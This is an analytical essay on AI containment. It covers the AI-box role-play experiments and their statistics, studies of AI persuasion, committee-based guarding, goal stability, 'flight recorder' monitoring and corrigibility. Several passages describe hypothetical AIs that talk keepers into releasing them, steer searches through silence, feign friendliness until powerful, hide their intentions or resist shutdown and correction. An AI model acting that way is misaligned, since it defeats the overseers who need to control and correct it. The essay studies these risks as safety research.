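*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* points out that a series of yes-or-no answers can add up to a complete design, though a single yes is of little use to an engineer. Suppose the keepers number about a million possible designs and ask the AI whether any design in the lower half meets the specification. If the answer is yes, they keep that half, and otherwise they keep the upper one. Twenty rounds of halving leave a single design. But if the keepers treat silence as a no, the AI can steer the search to whichever working design it prefers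 by staying silent whenever that design is in the upper half. The post's remedy is interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the AI until the chance of error is negligible. For a large class of problems, these can establish a no as firmly as a yes. If the keepers continue only after a proof of yes or no, the AI can halt the search by refusing to go on, but a completed search always ends at the lowest-numbered design that works.

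Such a box passes useful information while giving the AI almost no control over it, so it is an exception to the claim that every useful channel is a way out. It does not protect against flaws in the machine, since an AI that can subvert the checker or the hardware does not need to prove anything. The design may also be harmful in some way that the specification failed to exclude, although the AI would not have selected it for that harm. The keepers can ask only questions they know how to state mathematically. In 2001, nobody could state as a theorem that an AI was Friendly, so the makers of a seed AI could not have used this box to find out whether it was safe to let the AI out.

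## The AI-box experiments of 2002 and after

Until 2002, the case that an AI could persuade any keeper to release it consisted of stories and rough estimates. That year Yudkowsky played the chat games he had offered to confident supporters of keeping AI in a box. He played the AI and would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper did not release it.

### Two releases in 2002

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and he let the AI out. David McFadzean took the same role in July for $20 and also let the AI out. Beforehand, he knew what Russell had done but thought one case proved nothing, and he still could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI might say to change his mind.

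The players had agreed beforehand only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. On 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) announced both games to the Extropians list in *AI-Box Experiments* and linked to a page of suggested rules for future games.

Hal Finney, another list member, wrote that he would never have believed that people with a firm commitment could change their minds in two hours. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the game with McFadzean had lasted about four. The gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours, and the AI could go on for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to stay. Later players did not always keep this rule. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a version in which the gatekeeper wins automatically after two hours without releasing the AI. McFadzean would have won under that version, unless Yudkowsky had played differently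 against a deadline.

### The rules written afterwards

Yudkowsky based the suggested rules on his experience of the two games. He said he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both, and wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's. The 2002 games were therefore not strict trials of the published protocol. The protocol's main rules follow, along with which side each one helps compared with a real box.

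| Rule | Side it helps |
|---|---|
| The AI player supplies the results of every test on the AI, and the story of how its makers built it | AI |
| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed minimum time and cannot destroy the hardware before then | AI |
| One gatekeeper decides alone and has the authority to release the AI | AI |
| The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world | Gatekeeper |
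| Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts as a win for the AI | Gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper may refuse for bad reasons or none, and may drop out of character | Gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper has the final word in any dispute about the rules | Gatekeeper |

The gatekeeper also has the advantage of facing a human rather than an AI. Nobody has measured how much any of these rules matters, so it is unclear whether the game as a whole is easier or harder to win than a real confrontation.

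The rules require the gatekeeper to wait until the minimum time is up, which changes what the results mean. He cannot use the best defence Yudkowsky had been able to think of in 1999, which was to smash the machine at the first odd thought.

The requirement of a voluntary release, by contrast, excludes some escapes that would work in reality. If the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a nanotechnology device, or lets the AI send requests to websites, the AI player has still not won, although a real AI could obviously use either to escape. The game therefore leaves out harmful advice, which is the hardest escape route to block. A gatekeeper who holds firm for two hours has shown only that he will not release the AI deliberately.

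### Why the game begins after the takeoff

Other rules make sense only if the AI is already far more capable than its keepers. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper cannot say that it killed patients in testing unless the AI player says so. He can ask to inspect the source code, but the AI player decides what he sees, because the rules assume that the AI can rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. If he wants a week to consider, the players can just say that a week has passed.

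An AI partway through its growth would not have these powers. Its cure might fail in a way that its keepers could detect, and they might still understand some of its code. If it needed a week to think, they would have that week to consult other people or turn it off. The game skips this period and starts when the keepers have no technical means left to check the AI and can only decide whether to let it out.

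The AI-box experiment therefore tests the last step of the one-trial argument but not the premise about speed. The two players would have the same conversation whether the imagined AI had taken ten hours or thirty years to become so capable, so even if every gatekeeper gave in, that would be no evidence that self-improvement is fast.

An experiment on how people learn whom to trust suggests that the rule about test results matters a good deal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor, in most cases an AI model. The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary study got only 47 per cent right. In the early conversations, some of the models always argued for the correct answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When the experimenters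 revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants went along with the reliable models 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable ones 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, and past accuracy made no statistically reliable difference to how persuasive a model was.

A gatekeeper whose only test results come from the AI is like the participants without feedback. Real gatekeepers could do better as long as they can run tests the AI does not control. But feedback can also be dangerous. In the first experiment, 24 participants talked with a model that had a perfect record until it argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, and it persuaded them more often than chance would explain. Independent tests would expose an AI that always lies, but they would build trust in one that gives good answers until the question of its release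 comes up.

### Three games for larger stakes

Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated using a box to contain a transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how one would persuade them. In October 2008 he disclosed that he had since made exceptions. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars, $5,000 in his example, if he could get them to release him. They did not seem sincerely convinced that no AI could do it and were mostly curious, but the money tempted him. After making sure they could afford to lose, he played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

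His full record is therefore three releases in five games. Both small-stakes gatekeepers gave in, but only one of the three with large stakes did. Five games are too few to show that money strengthens resistance, although the results point that way. If stakes made no difference and three of the five gatekeepers were going to give in, both small-stakes players would be among them 30 per cent of the time.

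The direction of payment had also changed, since Russell and McFadzean stood to gain a little by refusing, whereas the later gatekeepers stood to lose a lot by agreeing. The later gatekeeper who agreed wrote years afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. He thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone who had a serious reason outside the game to win. If he is right, all three gatekeepers who agreed had little to lose.

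The large-stakes games were not necessarily more realistic, because the money rewarded only refusal. A real keeper has an enormous reason to refuse, but may also come to see an enormous reason to agree, such as the diseases a Friendly AI could cure. In a large-stakes game, a gatekeeper who became convinced that release was right within the story would still lose several thousand dollars by agreeing. With only $10 at stake, a gatekeeper may give in too easily because nothing depends on the decision. No sum of money reproduces the position of someone who believes that either releasing the AI wrongly or refusing wrongly could decide the future.

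### Games by other players

Justin Corwin also played the AI, in 26 games. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, he won many of them but not all. His games had no time limit, and he approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Corwin's gatekeepers had therefore not volunteered as people whom nobody could persuade, which removes one kind of self-selection but may also make his wins less surprising.

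Tuxedage, a LessWrong member, won a game and then received many challenges. Thinking that the win might have been luck, Tuxedage accepted challenges from the two highest bidders and lost to both. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 for giving in. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games and lost three.

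*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on how to build secure containers for AI, cites the games and describes Yudkowsky's result as replicated by others. Other people have won as the AI, but replication usually also requires a fixed procedure, and these games differed in length, stakes and choice of gatekeeper. The paper uses the games to support a modest recommendation that, past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations with people, and that at a higher level even its log files and performance figures need careful handling. That advice applies even if gatekeepers give in only occasionally.

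### What five games can show

Three releases in five games give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 per cent for the true release rate, assuming that every game had the same chance of ending in release and no game affected another. At the lower rate, only about one set of five games in forty would produce three or more releases, and at the upper rate, about as few would produce three or fewer. Under these assumptions, the results rule out a release rate of 1 per cent, but they are too few to show whether gatekeepers usually keep the AI in the box or almost never do.

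Even at the lower end of the interval, with a 15 per cent chance of release in each conversation, the keepers would be more likely than not to have let the AI out by the fifth. The interval accounts only for chance, and the main source of doubt is that the players chose themselves. Little is known about them except that they had followed the debate closely enough to want a game with Yudkowsky. People who are certain that nothing could persuade them may be unusually stubborn, or may have thought less than others about how they would respond. Nobody can calculate from these five games how a trained security officer would behave.

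The experiments are more useful as evidence of what is possible. Before the first game, each supporter of the box had claimed that nothing anyone said could change his mind, not that gatekeepers would hold out 90 per cent of the time. A single release refutes that claim for the person who made it. It also gives others who are equally confident some reason for doubt, because Russell and McFadzean had been just as sure.

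The larger claim is that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text terminal. Yudkowsky called this a "very strong claim" and wrote the AI player's rules to reflect it. The games support it only by extrapolation. If a person can sometimes win as the AI, something more persuasive than a person could presumably win more often, but the games don't show how much more often. The two losses are equally weak evidence against the claim, because they show only that one man, who was not transhuman, failed. Yudkowsky himself described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide, according to their own philosophy of science, whether that is better than no evidence.

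### Objections on the mailing list

Finney admired the results but asked Yudkowsky how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were determined, but Finney wanted to know what they thought would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that before each game, other people should question the gatekeeper in public and suggest reasons to hold firm. If readers could see how convinced the gatekeeper was, they would be much more impressed if he changed his mind.

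Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point, promised to suggest it the next time, and added it to his page. It would improve the game by giving outsiders a record of the gatekeeper's beliefs that neither player could revise afterwards. It might also change the result, because people find it harder to abandon a position they have just defended in public. That would make the game more realistic if actual keepers had to explain their duties to a board or a regulator. Yudkowsky never got round to adding the three later games to the page, so the page contains no such evidence about the gatekeepers who played for large sums.

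Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous and was not sure what experiments under such a protocol would prove. He wrote that the person simulating the AI might lie, and that the first lie could be agreeing to follow the rules.

Yudkowsky answered the point about cheating by saying that the AI wins only if the gatekeeper sends a public message that he let it out, so the AI player cannot break the rules and claim victory without the gatekeeper's consent. If the AI player can get that consent, Yudkowsky added, "that shows something in itself". He said the games were meant to show supporters of the box that they were wrong to think nothing could convince them against their will.

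This is a good answer to the charge that the AI player could cheat alone. It is weaker if both players might have a reason outside the game for wanting a release, because people would then learn little about real keepers from the gatekeeper's message, even though it was honest. Finney's interview would help, as would publishing the conversations.

Yudkowsky refused to publish the transcripts. When a list member posting as Zero Powers asked to see one, Yudkowsky replied that he did not want everyone reading it and saying that it would not have convinced them. He thought that if supporters of the box did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. On his page, he also justifies the secrecy as a way to spare both players embarrassment over trickery or obstinacy.

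He was right that hindsight would distort how people read a transcript. An argument aimed at one person after hours of conversation may look weak to a stranger. But readers most need to know whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that could move someone guarding a real AI, and secrecy hides that. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper believed in the scenario and changed his mind or got tired of the game.

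Some readers doubted that the games had taken place. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a participant who said he was a scientist pointed out that there were no logs or published results, and that the two players could have been one person with two accounts. He wrote that if he had found a way to talk a determined person into such a decision, he would want people to know how it worked. Another participant, Arenamontanus, knew some of those involved and thought them sincere, though possibly mistaken or biased. He wanted someone to run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and publish it so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

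Byzantine Laser wanted to know the methods because a list of them might help people design defences. Arenamontanus expected it to help only a little. The list would contain what unaided humans can think of, and building a box against it would be like chimpanzees building a trap that chimpanzees could not escape. This reply supports Yudkowsky's conclusion but weakens his case for secrecy. If an AI would go far beyond any human method, publishing the human ones would do little harm and would let others check the result. An independent judge who read the transcripts in confidence would avoid most of the difficulty on both sides. Yudkowsky's list of possible variants includes a third-party judge, but only to decide whether the gatekeeper had accepted a harmful gift.

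### One guard or a system of guards

Arenamontanus also passed on a counterexample from a colleague. Many real prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few get out that way. He thought this was because prisons leave the decision to a system rather than to one person. The system can punish disloyal guards, check decisions and enforce its rules, which makes it much harder to persuade than any of its members.

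Byzantine Laser suggested guarding an AI the way prisons guard inmates. A guard who wants to free a prisoner still has to get past another guard at the front door, who has less interest in that prisoner, so the first guard is less likely to try. The makers of an AI could likewise give control of the computers, and especially of any link to the outside world, to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another participant observed that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without having the keys to their cells. Arenamontanus agreed but noted that someone could free the AI without a key, by running a program for it or by following advice that seemed harmless. He proposed sending the AI's answers to a different person from the one who asks the questions.

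The 2002 rules exclude all of this. They allow one gatekeeper, who may ask the AI to respond to advice from imaginary friends but may not make it talk to a simulated committee. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants others could try, and in July 2002 Anders Sandberg proposed a role-played version on the Extropians list, with a committee and a public in the same room and the AI at the other end of a computer link. Yudkowsky wanted to hear the results but asked him to label them as role-playing. He wrote that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas finding that the AI had no chance would have been a perfectly good answer in the experiment.

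How much a committee helps depends on how it decides. Suppose, for illustration, that three keepers make up their minds independently, each with the same probability of agreeing to a release.

| Chance that one keeper agrees | All three must agree | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 60% | 22% | 65% |

If all three keepers must agree to release the AI, the committee is always safer than a single keeper. If a majority is enough, the committee is safer when each keeper is more likely to refuse than agree, but less safe when the AI can usually persuade a keeper.

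The weak point here, as with repeated use of a box, is the assumption of independence. Three people with the same training and hopes for the project may all fall for the same argument. The comparison with prisons is also limited. Guards are roughly as clever as their prisoners, know what prisoners want, and can learn from centuries of failed and successful escapes. A prison also does not need its prisoners' advice, whereas an organisation that runs an AI expects to profit from what it says. Arenamontanus himself doubted that anyone could prove a system secure against a superintelligence, so its designers would never know whether they were being prudent or wasting their effort.

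Still, the comparison shows how narrow the tested case is. When Colin Hales questioned the whole set-up, Yudkowsky replied that proposals for other kinds of box are moot if one can clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. Five games against single gatekeepers do not demonstrate this for an organisation that divides its keys among people who never speak to the AI. The gatekeeper who lost the large-stakes game also said that it did not show boxes were useless, and he went on supporting some kind of box as a cheap and possibly helpful precaution.

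### Persuasion measured in 2026

In the games, a person stood in for the AI because no persuasive machine existed. By 2026 researchers could test persuasive AI directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers published their plans before collecting data.

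In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI model or a human, and participants were not told which. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers. Others had come through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, had reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition, or worked as professional canvassers. The best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and 43 of them later came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

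| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to people who chatted about something unrelated. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two studies, and none reliably beat the AI average.

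The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They first talked to an AI, talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or had an unrelated chat. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These data are far better than those from the box games because they come from large samples, with random assignment and a published method. They make one part of the 2002 argument much less speculative by showing that an AI can be more persuasive than expert humans through a text channel without being transhuman in general. But the participants did not face a decision like whether to release an AI. They had not resolved in advance to resist, and nobody rewarded them for resisting. A 13-point shift on an agreement scale does not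 commit a person to anything, and the most anyone could give away was £1. The persuaders were strangers whom the participants would probably never meet again, whereas a keeper might talk to the same AI every day for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would increase the effect.

When they surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. They also detected no lasting effect on donations. This fading does little to protect a box, because the AI has to persuade a gatekeeper only for as long as it takes to open it. But an organisation could use the fading by requiring gatekeepers to wait some months, without speaking to the AI, before confirming a decision to release it.

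The AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is the most useful result for designing a box, because keepers can impose such a limit on any text channel, whatever is at the other end. But the limit only brought the AI down to the level of a very good human persuader, and in three of Yudkowsky's five games a human typing at ordinary speed persuaded the keeper to open the box.

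## From failing restraints to getting the goals right first

Even if every box eventually fails, concluding that an AI's makers should work on its goals first requires three more claims: that someone will build a seed AI anyway, that its makers can give it good goals before takeoff, and that it will keep those goals while it rewrites itself. The makers might instead decide not to build a seed AI at all, or find that they can test its goals no better than they can test a box.

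The Institute's writers said least about the first claim. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that people who propose giving up AI wrongly assume that everyone can act together to do so. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues added that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it brings would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. Most of *Creating Friendly AI* concerns the other two claims, and it begins by attacking how people usually think about controlling an AI.

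### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky used the term "adversarial attitude" for the habit of treating an AI like a person who might rebel or betray us. He attributed it to instincts that people evolved for dealing with one another, and thought films about evil AIs helped spread it. He added that much of the fiction about rogue AIs follows older tales in which a wish or an order goes wrong. For example, a resentful djinn grants a wish for youth by turning the wisher into an infant. A golem, which lacks both resentment and understanding, digs a ditch ten miles long because nobody told it to stop.

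Yudkowsky complained that much of the debate about AI consisted of one person drafting a command full of special clauses and another finding a disastrous way to misread it. People who decide to cross a street do not worry that they will take "crossing" to mean paving it over, because a mind does not look for loopholes in wishes that it forms itself. He therefore wanted the AI to form the right wishes, so that nobody would have to impose them.

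Yudkowsky had two objections to imposed restraints. The first was that they deal with what an AI does long after it has started to go wrong: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." The second was that each restraint creates a need for more. A prohibition in the AI's mind needs another rule to stop the AI from removing it, and that rule needs protection too. The programmers must also block any line of thought that might lead the AI to question the rules, so they come to fear every gain in its understanding. He called this the Adversarial Swamp, and it is a serious problem for a seed AI, whose purpose is to become more intelligent.

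The second objection applies mainly to rules inside the AI's mind. A computer with no network connection stays disconnected whatever the AI thinks about that, and the AI's code needs no further rules. To argue against a physical box, Yudkowsky still needed the separate premise that the AI would become too capable for the box to contain. The first objection also makes a strong assumption, since keepers who can switch off an AI whose goals have gone wrong have lost time and money but not everything.

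### Why the programmers' code has no special authority

Yudkowsky argued that, to an AI able to rewrite itself, a line of code is only evidence that some programmer thought the line was a good idea. The AI therefore need not obey a rule written into its source code, though many people assume it must. In his example, writing a craving for ice cream into the code would work no better, in the long run, than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the console. If the message does not persuade the AI, the AI has no reason to keep the code.

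If programmers wrote code that made a young AI believe the sky was green and ignore all evidence to the contrary, it would believe this until it became able to examine its own beliefs. Then it would find the anomaly and correct it. The features that last are the ones the AI would have invented for itself. If someone replaces its sorting algorithm with a slower one, the AI will put the faster one back, and if someone deletes the algorithm and all memory of it, the AI will eventually invent it again. Programmers may add a feature the AI cannot yet justify, provided it will be able to justify it later.

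This claim applies only to an AI that reviews its whole design and keeps only what it approves of. A program that never examines a module will leave it alone. Yudkowsky accepted that Lenat's protected code had worked for Eurisko. He thought sealing off the goals would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but rejected it as a long-term solution.

The claim also raises a problem for his own plan. The programmers put the AI's goals in place too, so the AI might seem equally free to discard them.

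### Gandhi and the stability of goals

Yudkowsky answered this with the example of Gandhi, who could have chosen to be evil but did not want to, because he cared about people and becoming evil would have led to people being hurt. Similarly, a Friendly AI could put unFriendly goals into its own code but would not want to, because it would predict that they would lead to unFriendly actions. Yudkowsky's answer to the question of how to keep a self-modifying AI from changing its goals was "You don't!" The programmers' task was to build an AI that sees harmful changes as undesirable.

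In the 2010 version, Gandhi refuses a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. Yudkowsky and colleagues inferred that most utility functions, which rank outcomes by desirability, should survive an AI's changes to itself if the AI can predict what those changes will do. They concluded that the designer has to find, among all possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, and does not need to add a "conscience module" to hold an AI back from what it prefers.

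Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued more generally against the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on The Basic AI Drives*, expected any sufficiently advanced system to develop certain drives, or tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". One is a drive to make its goals precise. In the talk transcribed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he considered a chess program that its makers also want to play checkers. Before each action, it has to decide how much each game matters, which a utility function specifies. In the published paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all systems will then protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed some exceptions. His definition of drives allows that designers might counteract them, though he had doubts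 about internal limits on self-improvement.

The Gandhi argument depends on Gandhi knowing what the pill does. He might swallow it if it were labelled "vitamins", and an early self-improving AI would often be unsure what a change to its code would do. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that an AI may have to make a million changes in a row without any of them having catastrophic effects. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the goals would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving all of them. To raise that to 99 per cent, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred million. An AI therefore needs to be very good at predicting the effects of its own changes before anyone can rely on its goals to stay fixed.

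The argument also applies to bad goals. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would refuse a pill that made it care about people, because taking it would lead to fewer paperclips. So an AI will probably keep whatever goals it has when it becomes able to protect them. This gives the makers a strong reason to work on goals early, but it also means a mistake in the goals could be as permanent as an escape.

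### Safeguards that the AI should want

Yudkowsky wanted what he called unity of will, in which the programmers and the AI reach the same decisions because they share the same goals and neither reasons in its own favour. He thought this would be easier for an AI than for a person, because an AI has no evolved tendency to favour itself. He still did not conclude that makers should do without restraints.

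Suppose that someone asks a young Friendly AI to assess another AI of similar design. It would probably reply that the other AI is new and untested and should have safeguards. Since the same facts are true of itself, it should reach the same conclusion about itself. A safeguard is worth having, on this reasoning, if

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost

where *p* is the chance that the AI's goals have gone wrong or will do so, and the cost is how much the safeguard hampers an AI whose goals are still good. If *p* is 1 per cent, a Friendly AI should accept any safeguard that prevents more than 99 times as much harm as it costs.

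His main example was a rule that the AI should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. A Friendly AI could imagine a case where hiding them was right because the programmers had made a serious mistake and were about to damage its goals. But an AI whose own goals had failed might justify concealment by the same reasoning. Yudkowsky thought a failure on the AI's side was more probable and more disastrous. The AI should therefore want a safeguard that blocks every attempt at concealment, even those its future self considers justified, because its future self's judgement may have failed.

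He expected a young AI to follow its programmers even when it thought they were about to make a catastrophic error, after objecting as much as it could. It would defer to them only while they really were the better judges, and they could not make it defer more by overstating their confidence. If they said they were 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred statements and the AI found that only 95 were true, it would start to read "99 per cent" as 95.

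By the same reasoning, a young Friendly AI should also agree to run in a box. The 2001 doctrine thus ranked goals above restraints but still allowed restraints such as the box and the improvements counter. These safeguards must be strong even if the AI agrees to them while its goals are good, because they have to work if its goals go wrong, when it may be trying to defeat them.

### A record of the AI's thoughts

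Yudkowsky expected that an AI whose goals had gone wrong, if it was intelligent enough to plan, would pretend to be Friendly until it reached superintelligence. It might hide its new goals so well that no one inspecting it would find them unless they happened to notice the moment when it decided to hide them.

He proposed a "flight recorder" for this problem. The AI runs on hardware whose behaviour depends entirely on its starting state and its inputs. The recorder stores every input and every change to the code, timed to the processor's clock tick, on media that nobody can overwrite. The makers can then rebuild the AI's exact state at any past moment and search for the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions", however briefly it appeared. To stay hidden, the AI would have to defeat today's inspection tools and every tool that people might develop later.

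The recorder has to run from the first version of the AI that could affect later ones. Checking a complete history takes as much computing as the AI has ever used, so after a three-year project the check might take another three years. People also have to write the inspection tools without the AI's help. Yudkowsky thought that only very well-funded projects could afford all this, and that it would reduce the makers' anxiety much more than the risk.

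He also described a "poor man's flight recorder", a part of the system that the programmers and the AI build together. It writes a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI cannot alter. This works only if the intention to deceive shows up in the summary, a person recognises it, and the system records it before the AI can carry out the deception.

Neither recorder stops the AI from doing anything. If takeoff lasts a few hours, evidence found a year later is useless. Recording needs another safeguard that gives people time to read the records, such as the counter's halt.

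### The position from 2004 to 2010

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided the work on Friendly AI into three problems. One was keeping a well-specified aim constant while the AI modifies itself, which he by then considered "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". Choosing a good aim was harder, and designing a framework in which an aim does not accidentally wipe out humanity was the hardest. As an example, he imagined an AI trained to make people smile that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

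Yudkowsky began his answer to the problem of choosing an aim with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew the facts. He proposed that the AI work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree.

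This plan also includes restraint, but the AI applies it to itself. If people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement among people than bringing something about.

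The 2010 summary cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risk for the term "Friendly AI". In the summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they became powerful, because being destroyed would prevent them from pursuing their goals. They did not mention boxes, but their warning is a reason to distrust boxes as a way of judging an AI. They also put more weight on proof than Yudkowsky had in 2001. Inspecting Deep Blue's program cannot show that it will beat Kasparov, but it might show that the program searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Similarly, they hoped to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, even if nobody could guarantee that it would succeed. They thought this was possible because computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic.

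A proof of this kind would not depend on how the AI behaves in a test, so an AI could not defeat it by pretending. But nobody had a definition of benevolence as exact as the definition of winning at chess. Yudkowsky and colleagues called human values extremely complicated and suggested having the AI learn them from people. They also did not want to make present values permanent, since an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery.

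### Goals may get only one trial too

The fourth premise of the numbered argument against boxes is that tests on a weaker AI do not show whether a box will hold a stronger one. If that is a good reason to distrust a box, it is also a good reason to distrust the makers' choice of goals, because a weak AI's good behavior does not show how a stronger one will behave. A weak AI that has bad goals and can plan may also behave well only because its makers are watching.

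In 2001 Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He thought an AI might be unable to reason usefully about moral philosophy until it was quite intelligent, and that a hard takeoff could become possible before then. In that case, the programmers would have to let takeoff begin with that part of the design largely untested.

He relied on an architecture that could recover from the programmers' mistakes. An ordinary goal system cannot do this. Suppose an AI has three goals that it regards as correct by definition, and its programmers try to remove the third. If the AI stops them, its future self will pursue all three goals instead of only two, which is better as judged by its present goals.

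Researchers now call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Adding a shutdown button to an AI with fixed goals does not make it corrigible. If the AI values shutdown less than carrying on, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it values shutdown more, it has a reason to get them to press it. Its makers could try to balance the two values exactly, but then the AI would have no reason to keep the button working.

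### Treating goals as evidence

Yudkowsky's solution, which he called external reference semantics, was to make the AI uncertain about its goals. The AI would treat its current description of Friendliness as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself. It would treat what its programmers say as evidence, because they know something about what the hypotheses describe.

He worked through an example in which the AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and estimates how the programmers would respond in each.

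| Programmers' response | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Chance that X is Friendly, given the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| No comment | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One sentence from the programmers almost settles the question. An AI that reasons this way also has a motive to keep listening to them. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's present description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the plan has only an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. The AI can raise that chance by improving the description, so it should not want to lose the programmers as a source of information.

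Yudkowsky used a series of imagined conversations to show how much the outcome depends on the details of an AI's goals. In the first, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. Its goals are fixed, so it refuses to reconsider, because that would mean fewer copies. A second AI, whose real goal is the programmer's satisfaction, plans to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied with everything. A third understands that its goals should reflect what a sane programmer wants, and it accepts his correction, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. A fourth, which has also learned to be cautious, asks first because it reasons that waiting ten seconds does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

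### Whether the problem disappears or moves

With the fourth AI, the makers no longer have to write a perfect list of goals. Instead, they have to build an AI that correctly treats their words as evidence and keeps doing so, and they might get that wrong.

Yudkowsky described one way an AI could appear to have the right goals without having them. A programmer might attach a number to each goal, call it a probability, and have it change whenever certain signals arrive. The AI might then pursue the signals themselves. While the programmers control the keyboard, it could look just like an AI that wants to learn what Friendliness is, but the difference would become obvious once it could control the keyboard itself. A test on a weak AI would therefore miss this flaw for much the same reason it would miss a weakness in a box.

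The AI could also be wrong about how often its programmers make mistakes. In the table, they mistakenly approve of an unFriendly action 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the AI has become so good at making unFriendly actions look attractive that the programmers approve of half of them. After they approve of X, the chance that it is unFriendly is then 6.5 per cent, not 0.14 per cent. An AI that used the original figures would underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly 50.

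Another difficulty is that the AI becomes surer of its goals as it learns. An AI that is 10 per cent unsure of its goals has a good reason to let people correct it, but one that is 0.1 per cent unsure has much less reason. This does no harm if the AI has learned the right goals, but if it has become confident in the wrong ones, it has little reason to accept correction when its makers most need to correct it.

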